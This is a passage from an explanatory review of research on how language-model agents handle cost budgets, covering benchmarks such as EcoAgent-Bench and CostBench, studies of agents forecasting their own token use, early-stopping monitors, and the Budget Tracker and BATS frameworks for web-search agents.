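However, reluctance to start using tools can't explain everything, because between 24 and 41 of the 115 runs at each budget did use one. At 644 units, the budget easily covered research, yet at most three of the runs that used a tool chose it. GPT-5.4 therefore rarely escalated to research even after it had begun to look for evidence.

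GPT-5.4 was probably also replying without reasoning first. Wu, Gong and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, the model accepts a temperature setting only when its reasoning effort is "none," the default. The guide recommends asking the model to outline its steps in this mode, and warns that its choice of tools can be less reliable early in a session. It also says that a harness that drops the label marking interim messages can treat a remark before a tool call as the final answer. This would look like reluctance to use tools.

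Experiments on a simpler choice suggest that reasoning could make a large difference. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had models predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking. The prompt included a rule of thumb and how often that rule was right. The model then decided whether to act on its prediction or refer the case to a human.

In one version, the prompt set the cost of a wrong action at four times the cost of a referral. If a referral costs 1 and the prediction has probability p of being right, acting has an expected cost of 4(1 − p). This exceeds 1 when p is below 75 percent, so the model should refer those cases and act on the rest. The table shows how often each model made the right choice.

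| Model | Cost not stated, little or no reasoning | Cost stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved greatly when it was told the cost and also reasoned, but stating the cost alone barely helped and reasoning alone didn't help. The runs with more reasoning covered only 50 scenarios per condition. These results support the idea that GPT-5.4 might have used its budget better if it had reasoned first. The comparison isn't exact, because these models were told how accurate the rule was, while an agent in EcoAgent-Bench has to judge for itself whether it has enough evidence.

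Closely related models also differ in how reluctant they are to escalate. When the prompt gave no cost, GPT-5-mini escalated more than half the time only if the rule's accuracy was below about 53 percent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at accuracies up to about 91 percent. GPT-5.4's behavior is therefore weak evidence of how its successors behave, especially since OpenAI made medium reasoning the default for GPT-5.5.

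Wu, Gong and colleagues conclude that putting a budget in the prompt isn't enough, and that the agent has to consider it when choosing each action. Planners such as the one in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) build a price check into the agent itself.

### Why the coding agents' scores don't measure thrift

EcoAgent-Bench also has results for Claude Code and for Codex, and they are much higher.

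| Agent | Strict success | Upgrade group | Save group | Economic consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 65.1% | 54% | 96% | 53.6% |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 56.9% | 45% | 90% | 44.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | 50% | 74% | 49.5% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4-mini | 53.9% | 46% | 74% | 46.4% |

It would be easy to read this table as showing that newer agents handle money far better. But these agents worked in folders of files with a different price list, and the harness didn't record which priced actions they took. Wu, Gong and colleagues instead calculated a stand-in for cost after each run:

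Cost = 10 + 0.5T + 10M + 5N

T is the running time in seconds, M is the number of files the agent changed, and N is the number it created. An agent that took 34 seconds and changed one file would have a cost of 37, which is the average for Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The cost would be the same whether the agent had used the lowest-cost action on its list or the 200-unit research request. No run reached the limit on this measure, so "strict success" for these agents means only a right answer. An agent could have made the research request every time without lowering its score.

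The instructions in each folder described the tools available for that family of tasks, so they may also have hinted at the right decision. Wu, Gong and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from these runs about how frugal the agents were. The scores show that the agents could answer many of the questions, but not whether they would have done so within a budget.

### Finding the cheapest route

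To choose well in EcoAgent-Bench, an agent has to judge whether cheap evidence is enough and compare prices. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026; first released November 2025) tests only the comparison of prices, because every valid route in the benchmark leads to the same result. GPT-5 is the strongest of the ten models it tests.

The tasks involve planning a trip. To choose a destination, for example, the agent must settle the traveler's preferences, search for candidates, filter them one or more times and make a final selection. Each step has its own tool, with a random price between 15 and 25 units. Other tools combine consecutive steps at a single price, which may be slightly more or less than the sum of the separate prices. No tool can cover the whole task, so a five-step task can be completed with 15 different sequences of tools and an eight-step task with 127.

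The agent has no budget limit. It is prompted to minimize total cost alone, by listing every route, adding up the prices and taking the cheapest. Misunderstanding what the user wants therefore can't explain a failure, as it could in the web-search experiment. The main measure is how often the agent follows the cheapest route exactly, counting only runs that complete the task. The table also gives the average amount it overspends on five-step tasks, which cost about 100 units in total.

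| Model | Cheapest route, 5 steps | Cheapest route, 8 steps | Average overspend, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 74.8% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 35.2% | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.8% | not reported | 0.25 |
| GLM-4.5 | 54.3% | not reported | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 6.3% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.5% | 1.6% | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.9% | not reported | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.3% | 5.3% | 0.48 |
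| GPT-4o | 13.7% | not reported | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | not reported | 0.30 |
| Simple rule | 10.8% | 3.4% | 0.27 |

A simple rule is to always take the tool with the lowest price per step. It finds the cheapest route only about one time in nine, yet it overspends by less than Gemini, which finds it five times out of six. This is possible because the routes cost almost the same. The price of a combined tool differs from the total price of its parts by a random amount, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 units for a tool that combines two steps and 0.2 for one that combines four. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the best route costs 83.40 units and the agent's route costs 84.33. The agent gets no credit because it overspent by 1.1 percent.

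Calling a tool again after it has worked is a much more expensive mistake, wasting at least 15 units. Without the runs with repeated or unnecessary calls, Gemini's average overspend falls from 0.31 to 0.015 and DeepSeek's from 2.22 to 0.20. These two models wasted most of the money on redundant calls, which they could have avoided without comparing prices.

Models that wrote out more of the possible routes tended to score higher, but they wrote out a smaller share of the routes as tasks grew longer. When Liu and colleagues made the price differences larger, the models found the cheapest route more often. This is encouraging for practical use, where one tool may cost ten times as much as another and an agent can notice the difference without adding up the cost of 127 routes.

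### When prices change midway

In another version of CostBench, the price of every tool changes while the agent is working. The agent isn't notified, but the new prices appear in the tool descriptions, and the prompt includes an instruction to check these at every step. GPT-5's rate of finding the cheapest route fell by around 20 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. In the hardest version, GPT-5 found the cheapest route only 34.9 percent of the time. On seven-step tasks, Qwen3-14B never found it after two price changes.

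Liu and colleagues also made a tool unavailable, which, unlike a price change, triggers a message to the agent. This altered the best route more than a price change did, but it hurt the models' performance less. They infer that part of the difficulty is noticing that prices have changed. An agent that has already made a plan has little reason to reread a price list unless it remembers being instructed to.

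An agent that missed the price change and kept to its original plan would usually pay less than 1 percent more than necessary, though, because the new prices follow the same formula as the old ones and a combined tool still costs about as much as its separate steps. A change that made one route twice as expensive as another would better test whether agents notice price changes that matter.

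## Whether agents can forecast what a task will cost

The agents in EcoAgent-Bench and CostBench could look up the price of every action, but the cost of a whole task also depends on how many actions it takes. An agent with 50,000 tokens left needs some idea of whether finishing will take 20,000, which would leave enough to check its work, or 200,000, in which case it should stop, ask for more or aim for something smaller.

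In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming jobs that each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the jobs so that a model could do about half of them. The models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so most models accepted too many jobs. GPT-4.1 made almost no profit throughout the series, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to decline more jobs and did better.

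*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two kinds of budget that an agent may have to forecast. An *internal budget* covers the agent's own computation, measured in tokens. An *external budget* covers what its actions commit, such as money, time or stock. An agent that manages a warehouse might commit $50,000 with a command of only 30 tokens.

### Forecasts before the task starts

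Good forecasts would greatly help coding agents because coding tasks are expensive and vary widely in cost. In tests by Bai and colleagues, agents used about seven million more tokens on the most expensive software bug than on the cheapest. Human judgments of difficulty predicted token use poorly. Of the bugs that experts expected to take a developer less than 15 minutes, 6.7 percent required more tokens than the average bug expected to take more than an hour.

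Bai and colleagues had each of their eight models forecast its own token use. The agent could read the code and run existing tests, but had to give an estimate instead of attempting a repair. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so those forecasts accounted for about 15 percent of the variation. All eight models tended to underestimate their use, especially of input tokens, which make up most of the cost.

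One run on a bug often costs twice as much as another on the same bug, so no early forecast can be exact, but that variation doesn't explain why the forecasts were too low. The prompt included a worked example with an estimate of 1.27 million tokens, and without that example Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 underestimated even more.

Forecasting can also be expensive. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the forecast cost more than twice as much as the repair. For Sonnet 4.5 it cost about a third as much as the repair, and for GPT-5.2 less than 6 percent as much. Bai and colleagues suggest using such forecasts to warn users about expensive tasks rather than to quote a price.

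A range shows uncertainty that a single number leaves out, but models tend to make their ranges too narrow. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for ranges that should contain the actual token use 90 percent of the time. The ranges did so 52.7 percent of the time before the task and 77.0 percent once it was under way. A small separate program, trained on records of earlier runs, reached 82.0 and 91.2 percent. However, the program's single best estimates were on average slightly less accurate than those of the best competing method before the run began, and more accurate only afterward. This suggests that much of what determines the cost emerges only during the work.

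Newer models tend instead to overestimate, at least when forecasting time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take, then timed the work. The forecasts were too high 83 percent of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 63 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. They were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, but rose roughly in proportion to the actual times. Time is an imperfect proxy for token use because it depends partly on how fast the provider runs the model. Still, underestimation may not be a permanent feature of language models.

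### A forecast at every turn

A forecast made at the start can't use anything the agent learns along the way, so Lin and colleagues test forecasts from successive points in a run. They first let the agent work through the task without a budget and record each turn and its cost. They then give the same model the record up to turn 1, then up to turn 2, and so on. Each time, the model must either give a range for the remaining cost or say that the task can't be finished within a given budget. Because the forecasts are made afterward, they don't add to the cost of the run.

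For runs that succeed, the score for a forecast from L to H, when the true remaining cost is R, is

S = 1 − (H − L)/R if R lies between L and H, and 0 otherwise

The score can't fall below zero, and declaring that a successful run is impossible also scores zero. Suppose the true remaining cost is 1,000 tokens.

| Forecast | Contains 1,000? | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 to 1,050 | Yes | 100 | 0.9 |
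| 800 to 1,200 | Yes | 400 | 0.6 |
| 400 to 1,400 | Yes | 1,000 | 0 |
| 700 to 950 | No | 250 | 0 |
| Impossible | – | – | 0 |

This score favors narrow ranges so strongly that a perfect forecaster would often miss the true cost. If the remaining cost is equally likely to be anything from 500 to 1,500 tokens, the range with the best expected score is about 960 to 1,500, which misses 46 percent of the time. The agent has to give a range that is as tight as possible but still contains the true cost, and its prompt doesn't include the score or a level of confidence. A hit rate of 50 percent, meaning that half the ranges contain the true cost, is therefore not necessarily bad.

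Lin and colleagues used four environments.

| Environment | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push two boxes onto targets in a grid puzzle | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answer a question that needs several facts | 3,500 tokens |
| SWE-bench | Repair a real software bug | 160 turns, with forecasts in tokens |
| Warehouse | Order and ship stock for an electronics distributor | Dollars, weeks and storage space |

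The first three have internal budgets. Warehouse has an external budget with three limits that interact, since extra stock may raise sales but also takes up space. Warehouse has no natural definition of success, so Lin and colleagues gave each recorded run a cash target and limits on the three resources, chosen so that half the runs met them.

The table shows how often each model succeeded and then its hit rate. Warehouse has only a hit rate.

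| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% / 30% | 76% / 23% | 56% / 46% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% / 22% | 71% / 37% | 52% / 45% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% / 23% | 54% / 21% | 39% / 9% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% / 44% | 68% / 21% | 35% / 36% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33% / 7% | 35% / 0% | 7% / 11% | 17% |

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, forecasts were more often too low than too high. Forecasts changed as the models saw more of a run but didn't reliably improve. In Warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the forecasts with a simple rule that assumes each remaining turn will use as much as the average turn so far. The models' forecasts were usually more accurate than this rule for storage space, but often weren't for money.

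Of the five models, GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning switched off and the other four ran with it set to low, with at most 800 tokens per reply. Reasoning greatly improved decisions about escalation in the experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, and it might also improve forecasts.

### Whether better agents forecast better

Lin and colleagues conclude that skill at a task and skill at forecasting its cost are only weakly related, with a correlation of about 0.35. But in different places, *BAGEN* describes this figure as the correlation between success rate and hit rate, between success rate and how well a model distinguishes feasible runs from impossible ones, and between the two forecasting measures. The second description refers to 20 combinations, but only 15 have a success rate, because Warehouse has none.

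Across those 15 combinations of model and environment, the published success rates correlate at about 0.44 with the hit rate and 0.45 with the feasibility measure. Both correlations depend heavily on Qwen3-235B, which had the lowest success rate in all three environments and generally forecast badly. Without it, they are about −0.06 and −0.20. The remaining 12 combinations are too few to establish a negative relationship, but there is no sign in them that the better agents among the other four models are also better forecasters.

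### Recognizing failure too late

On runs that eventually failed, the models still called success feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. They changed their forecasts sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when there was little budget left to save. Some of these forecasts were reasonable at the time. It makes sense to call a run with a 60 percent chance of success feasible, even though 40 percent of such runs fail, and the models could not express doubt about success because they had to answer with either a range or "impossible".

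In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second copy of each model review the work on 100 difficult software tasks and estimate the chance of success at three points.

| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate after 25% of the run | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% |
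| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% |

The estimates fell about as much for runs that succeeded as for runs that failed, so the decline does not show that the agents were becoming aware of failure. At the last point, a successful run had a higher estimate than a failed one 53 percent of the time with GPT-5.2 Codex and 52 percent with Opus 4.5, barely better than chance. Gemini did somewhat better, at 64 percent. A rule that stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped many that succeeded.

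When Barkan and colleagues instead questioned the agent itself after every tool call, all the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they worked through software repairs. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear whether questioning the agent rather than a reviewer explains the different results.

### Stopping runs that seem likely to fail

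Even an imperfect forecast can save money if false alarms are rare. Lin and colleagues calculated that having the harness stop each run the first time the model labeled it impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings varied greatly between environments.

| Model | Search-R1 | Sokoban | SWE-bench | Warehouse | All four |
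|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0% | 31% | 20% | 91% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4% | 11% | 29% | 42% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 28% | 45% | 74% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 48% | 51% | 71% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19% | 13% | 7% | 85% | 39% |

Warehouse accounts for much of the total. Half its cases are impossible by design, and some targets are far out of reach, such as earning nearly twice as much cash as the recorded run did, so a model can often rule them out early. Warehouse also produced 545 of the 562 false alarms. Most Search-R1 runs ended after a few turns, which left little to save.

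The SWE-bench results are more encouraging. None of the five models raised a false alarm in 512 forecasts each, and three would have saved more than a quarter of the tokens in failed runs. But each model had only 18 to 40 failed runs, of which the policy stopped five to 12. Coding agents do have room to save tokens, since Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more on the 100 bugs that all eight failed to repair than on the 230 that all eight repaired. The difference was about two million tokens per bug for Kimi K2 but less than half a million for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

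These savings leave out the cost of the forecasts themselves, which can be large enough to cancel them. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give a simple condition for early stopping to lower the cost per solved task:

g > m + r

When Claude Opus 5 monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6 on software repairs, stopping runs early avoided 16.0 percent of the agent's spending (g), but monitoring cost the equivalent of 44.9 percent of that spending (m), and the monitor mistakenly stopped 4.3 percent of successful runs (r). The cost per solved task rose by about a third, even though Opus 5 was the best predictor of failure in the study. In another test, 425 runs by GPT-5.6 Luna cost $28.44, and having GPT-5.6 Sol monitor them cost $33.20.

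Liang and colleagues instead trained a small monitor on finished runs, labeled by whether they had succeeded, to stop runs that were likely to fail. The monitor reads the agent's three most recent steps, and monitoring the same 425 runs cost 44 cents. It let 99.0 percent of the successful runs continue and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5 percent, but it caught only 5 percent of the failures. On a harder set of tasks, it lowered the cost per solved task by 24 percent but stopped 28 percent of the runs that would have succeeded.

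Cost per solved task is a questionable measure when the losses are that large. In the harder test, total spending fell by about 45 percent, but more than a quarter of the working repairs were lost. Whether that is a good trade depends on the value of a repair, which the condition above leaves out. In the easier test, a successful repair cost about nine cents without monitoring, and few users would give one up to save that amount.

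Other outside monitors also save tokens at the risk of stopping runs that would have succeeded. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) reports savings of 14.6 to 20.4 percent of all tokens on coding tasks, with a target of stopping no more than about 5 percent of successful runs. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), simple classifiers that read the model's hidden states predicted failure from the first turn. Their best result was on the text-based game TextCraft, where they cut generated tokens by 60.2 percent with a target of keeping 90 percent of successful runs.

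### Training a model to forecast

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make forecasts about simpler Sokoban puzzles, but not to keep to a budget. After training on 794 examples with correct answers, the model distinguished feasible from impossible runs with about 90 percent accuracy, up from 25.5 percent. Lin and colleagues infer that the model already had this ability and only needed to learn how to express it. The low starting score gives this some support, because guessing would have scored 50 percent, but the examples could also have taught the model something new.

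Forecasting the amount was harder. The share of ranges containing the true cost rose from 10.5 to 47 percent after a second stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards good forecasts, but the middle of the range was still typically off by 28 percent. A model trained to give much wider ranges included the true cost about 90 percent of the time, but the middle was typically off by about 170 percent. With reinforcement learning but without the examples, the model either labeled every run impossible or gave answers in the wrong format.

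The same two-stage method worked well for Search-R1, where 57 percent of the predicted ranges contained the true figure, and for costs in Warehouse, where 79 percent did. On SWE-bench, none did. The training also transferred poorly between tasks. Small models trained on Sokoban or Search-R1 kept only 17 to 36 percent of their score when they switched to the other.

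## Showing search agents their remaining budget

An agent that forecasts its costs badly might still use its budget sensibly if its harness kept showing it how much was left. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on web-search agents in *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. They first observed that allowing an ordinary agent more searches barely improved its answers.

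### Allowances that agents leave unused

The main benchmark, BrowseComp, has 1,266 questions whose answers take persistent searching to find. The agent can run a search, which returns ten results with a short snippet from each, or open a web page and read it. Each tool has its own limit. The plain agent follows ReAct, a common pattern in which the model writes a thought before each tool call.

| Model | Limit per tool | Searches used | Pages read | Runs that reached the search limit | Right answers |
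|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 9.2% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 22.8 | 1.0 | 42.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 28.9 | 1.2 | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 29.9 | 1.4 | 2.6% | 10.0% |

With 100 searches available, Pro typically stopped after 14, once it had either settled on an answer or judged that it was stuck. It read little more than one page per question and otherwise relied on snippets. Agents can also waste searches. Wang and Liu told VentureBeat that an agent without budget awareness may spend 10 or 20 calls on a vaguely related lead before it turns out to be useless.

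The plain agent doesn't know how many calls it has left, so a higher limit can only help runs that would have hit the lower one. Fewer than 1% of Pro's runs hit the limit of 50, so doubling it could hardly have changed the result, which explains part of the puzzle. The more interesting question is whether an agent that knows about the extra searches uses them well.

### The Budget Tracker

Liu and colleagues' remedy, the Budget Tracker, consists entirely of text in the prompt. It begins with advice for four levels of remaining budget.

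| Share of budget left | Searches per round | Pages per round | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5 varied queries | Up to 2–3 | Explore broadly |
| 30–70% | 2–3 precise queries | 1–2 | Fill gaps |
| 10–30% | 1 focused query | At most 1 | Check one fact or finish |
| Under 10% | 1 search or page in total, only if essential | | Answer "None" if still unsure and out of tools |

After every tool result, the harness adds a short block showing how many searches and pages the agent has used and how many of each remain. The prompt also includes an instruction to justify each choice of tool based on the remaining budgets.

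Because the levels are shares of the budget, the same advice leads to different behavior under different limits. An agent that runs four queries per round stays at the top level for eight rounds if it starts with 100 searches, but for only one round if it starts with 10. A model can therefore behave differently under different budgets just by following the table, without considering what another search is worth.

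Liu and colleagues compared the plain agent with the tracker version on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH (289 questions in Chinese) and HLE-Search (200 difficult academic questions that require searching). They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, with a limit of 100 calls per tool. The tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. A two-point gain on HLE-Search is only four questions, but gains in all nine combinations are unlikely to be luck.

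### What the tracker saves

To compare costs, Liu and colleagues add up what the agent spends on tokens and tools:

Cost = token cost + Σ cᵢPᵢ

Here cᵢ is the number of calls to tool i and Pᵢ is the price per call, set at a tenth of a cent for both searches and pages. At that price, the plain agent's 15.6 calls under a limit of 100 cost 1.6 cents, out of a total of 9.9 cents. The budget therefore limits tool calls, which make up less than a sixth of the total cost, although each call also adds tokens.

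These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp. The last column divides the cost per question by the share of right answers.

| Agent | Limit per tool | Searches | Pages | Cost per question | Right answers | Cost per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ | 10.3% | 50¢ |
| Plain | 30 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ | 10.5% | 76¢ |
| Plain | 100 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ | 12.6% | 79¢ |
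| With tracker | 10 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ | 12.8% | 53¢ |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that the tracker agent with a limit of 10 was as accurate as the plain agent with a limit of 100 and cost 31 percent less. Most of that saving comes from the lower limit, which by itself cut the plain agent's cost by almost half. When both agents had a limit of 10, the tracker agent did more within that limit. It cost 31 percent more than the plain agent but also answered more questions correctly, so the cost per correct answer was about the same.

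With larger limits, the tracker agent kept improving after the plain agent had leveled off. In a related test, whenever an agent tried to answer, the harness prompted it to use its remaining budget to look at more sources. The plain agent improved for a while and then refused to make more calls, while the tracker agent reached a higher accuracy. So the tracker provides a benefit beyond a general reminder that budget remains.

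### Whether the balance or the advice helps

In these experiments, the harness stopped the run as soon as either tool's budget ran out. Both agents faced this limit, but only the tracker agent was told its remaining budget. It also got a page of advice on how to search, so the two prompts weren't matched in length or content. Liu and colleagues print the tracker agent's full prompt but not the plain agent's, and they don't test the budget information and the advice separately, so the gain could come from either.

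Some of the changes in behavior seem to come from the advice in the prompt. At a limit of 10, the tracker agent read almost twice as many pages as the plain agent. Liu and colleagues interpret this as more deliberate resource management, but the prompt recommends reading two or three pages while the budget is high. Advice such as "Start with varied searches, read the best pages, then check the details" might help even an agent without a budget.

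A customer-service test also suggests that the tracker helps mainly through its advice. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of conversations with simulated customers. Without the tracker, the agent averaged 6.6 calls per task and succeeded 59.0 percent of the time, whether the limit was 30 or 50 calls. With the tracker and a limit of 50, it averaged 6.8 calls and succeeded 63.2 percent of the time. It typically finished with more than 80 percent of its budget left, so the balance would rarely have dropped below the top level, and watching it fall can't explain much of the gain. Some of the gain might be luck, because the share of tasks that the tracker agent solved in all four attempts differed by seven points between limits of 30 and 50, even though it came close to neither limit.

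Coding gives better evidence for the balance. On 500 software bugs, with a limit of 50 tool calls, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 36.8 percent without the tracker and 55.4 percent with it, using about 46 calls in both cases. Ten extra calls raised the plain agent's rate to 53.2 percent, which suggests that the lower limit had cut off many runs shortly before they would have finished. An agent that knows it has five calls left can submit what it has, and general advice about strategy can't provide that information. (Experiments on coding agents have since included a placebo to separate such effects.)

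*ContextBudget* (2026) tested whether showing a search agent its remaining budget helps on its own. The budget limited the length of the agent's history, and showing it brought only marginal gains. However, this version of the agent had no way to shorten its history, so it could do little with the information.

### BATS

Liu and colleagues also built a larger framework around the tracker, called BATS, for Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling. Suppose a question asks for a novelist, born in the 1950s, who trained as a vet and once lived in a lighthouse. BATS handles it as follows:

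1. The agent sorts the clues. Broad ones, such as the profession and the decade of birth, serve to find candidates, and narrow ones, such as the lighthouse, serve to check them.
2. It writes a plan as a branching checklist, and updates it with the result and cost of each step. Failed steps stay on the list so that the agent doesn't repeat them.
3. When it proposes an answer, a verification prompt has the model mark each clue as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify.
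4. The model then accepts the answer, continues with the same lead, or switches to another. It should continue if the error looks fixable and enough budget remains. It should switch if the lead is a dead end, if searches keep failing, or if too little budget remains to fix the current attempt.
5. After accepting an answer or switching leads, the agent starts again with a summary of what it has learned. When either tool's budget runs out, a model chooses among the accepted answers.

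One of these rules oddly treats a low balance as a reason to switch leads, although a new lead will often need more searches than the old one. The framework also has no option to stop before the budget runs out, since even an accepted answer leads to another attempt. BATS is thus a method for using up a budget well, and it provides no way to decide how much of that budget a question warrants.

These are the accuracy figures for the three versions of the agent, with a limit of 100 per tool.

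| Model | Benchmark | Plain | With tracker | BATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | BrowseComp | 12.6% | 14.6% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | BrowseComp-ZH | 31.5% | 32.9% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HLE-Search | 20.5% | 21.8% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BrowseComp | 9.7% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BrowseComp-ZH | 26.5% | 28.7% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | HLE-Search | 14.7% | 17.3% | 19.5% |
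| Claude Sonnet 4 | BrowseComp | 12.2% | 14.0% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | BrowseComp-ZH | 29.1% | 31.1% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | HLE-Search | 20.5% | 23.0% | 29.0% |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, BATS gains 12 points over the plain agent. The tracker accounts for two of these points, planning and verification for about four, and continuing to search after the first accepted answer for the remaining six. Liu and colleagues removed planning, verification or both, but they didn't test a version that kept both and hid the remaining budget, so it is unknown how much BATS depends on budget awareness.

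BATS also cost 11 times as much as the plain agent, at about $1.10 per question, and used 87 searches and 14 pages per question. Each right answer cost about $4.50, compared with 79 cents for the plain agent. A fairer baseline is a plain agent that answers the same question repeatedly until it has used its budget, then takes a majority vote. BATS was more accurate than this baseline at every budget on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions. On BrowseComp-ZH, a version of BATS that stopped at its first accepted answer got over 37 percent right for about 23 cents per question, while majority voting needed more than 50 cents to match it.

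### BATS with smaller models and budgets

Other researchers have had less success with BATS, mostly using much smaller budgets. *One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Search-o1, a simpler search agent, on seven sets of questions. Both agents had five searches and were told this limit.

| Model | BATS | Search-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4% | 34.7% |
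| Qwen3-4B | 20.4% | 28.6% |

These models may be too small to follow such elaborate instructions. The tracker's advice to start with three to five queries is also a poor fit for a budget of five, because it may leave none for a second round.

*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares BATS with the researchers' own method, in which a program scores each possible action by its likely value and cost. They allowed one to three tool calls and 100 to 500 tokens of output, and counted any run that went over as a failure. With Qwen3-32B, their method beat BATS in 10 of 16 combinations of benchmark and budget, and BATS was strongest at the larger budgets. This setting is hard for BATS because an agent with at most three calls can hardly abandon one lead and pursue another. A middle budget sometimes produced better answers than the largest one,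 which the researchers attribute to redundant searches and mistakes in settling on a final answer.

### Which design choices matter

McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, showed the agent its remaining budget in every run and varied other parts of the agent. When the searches run out, their harness removes the search tool and the model answers with what it has found. They tested six models: o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the six models' average accuracy on each of three question sets, with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

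| Questions | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | No search limit | No search limit, with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59.2% | 67.5% | 72.1% | 76.6% | 81.2% |
| HotpotQA | 56.1% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 74.9% | 80.3% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.4% | 24.9% | 28.5% | 34.4% | 41.1% |

McCleary and Ghawaly conclude that accuracy levels off after about three searches. The averages support this for HotpotQA, but removing the limit added another 4.5 points on TriviaQA and 5.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Models also differ in how much they benefit from more searches. On TriviaQA, GPT-4.1-mini was right about 86 percent of the time whether it had one search or many, while DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 55 to 86 percent.

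In the last column, the model writes a research plan before it starts searching. This raised average accuracy by about five to seven points, even though the agent could see its balance with or without a plan. A change of strategy can therefore improve accuracy more than the Budget Tracker did, without giving the agent any more information about its budget. The questions and models differ from those of Liu and colleagues, but the result makes it more plausible that much of the tracker's gain came from its advice.

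Extra searches often improved accuracy more than extra tokens did. On 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-4.1-mini got 55.8 percent right with 500 tokens and no search limit, but only 30.6 percent with 16,000 tokens and a single search. Extra tokens also helped on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several documents. With no search limit, the model's accuracy there rose from 58 percent with 4,000 tokens to 80 percent with 16,000.

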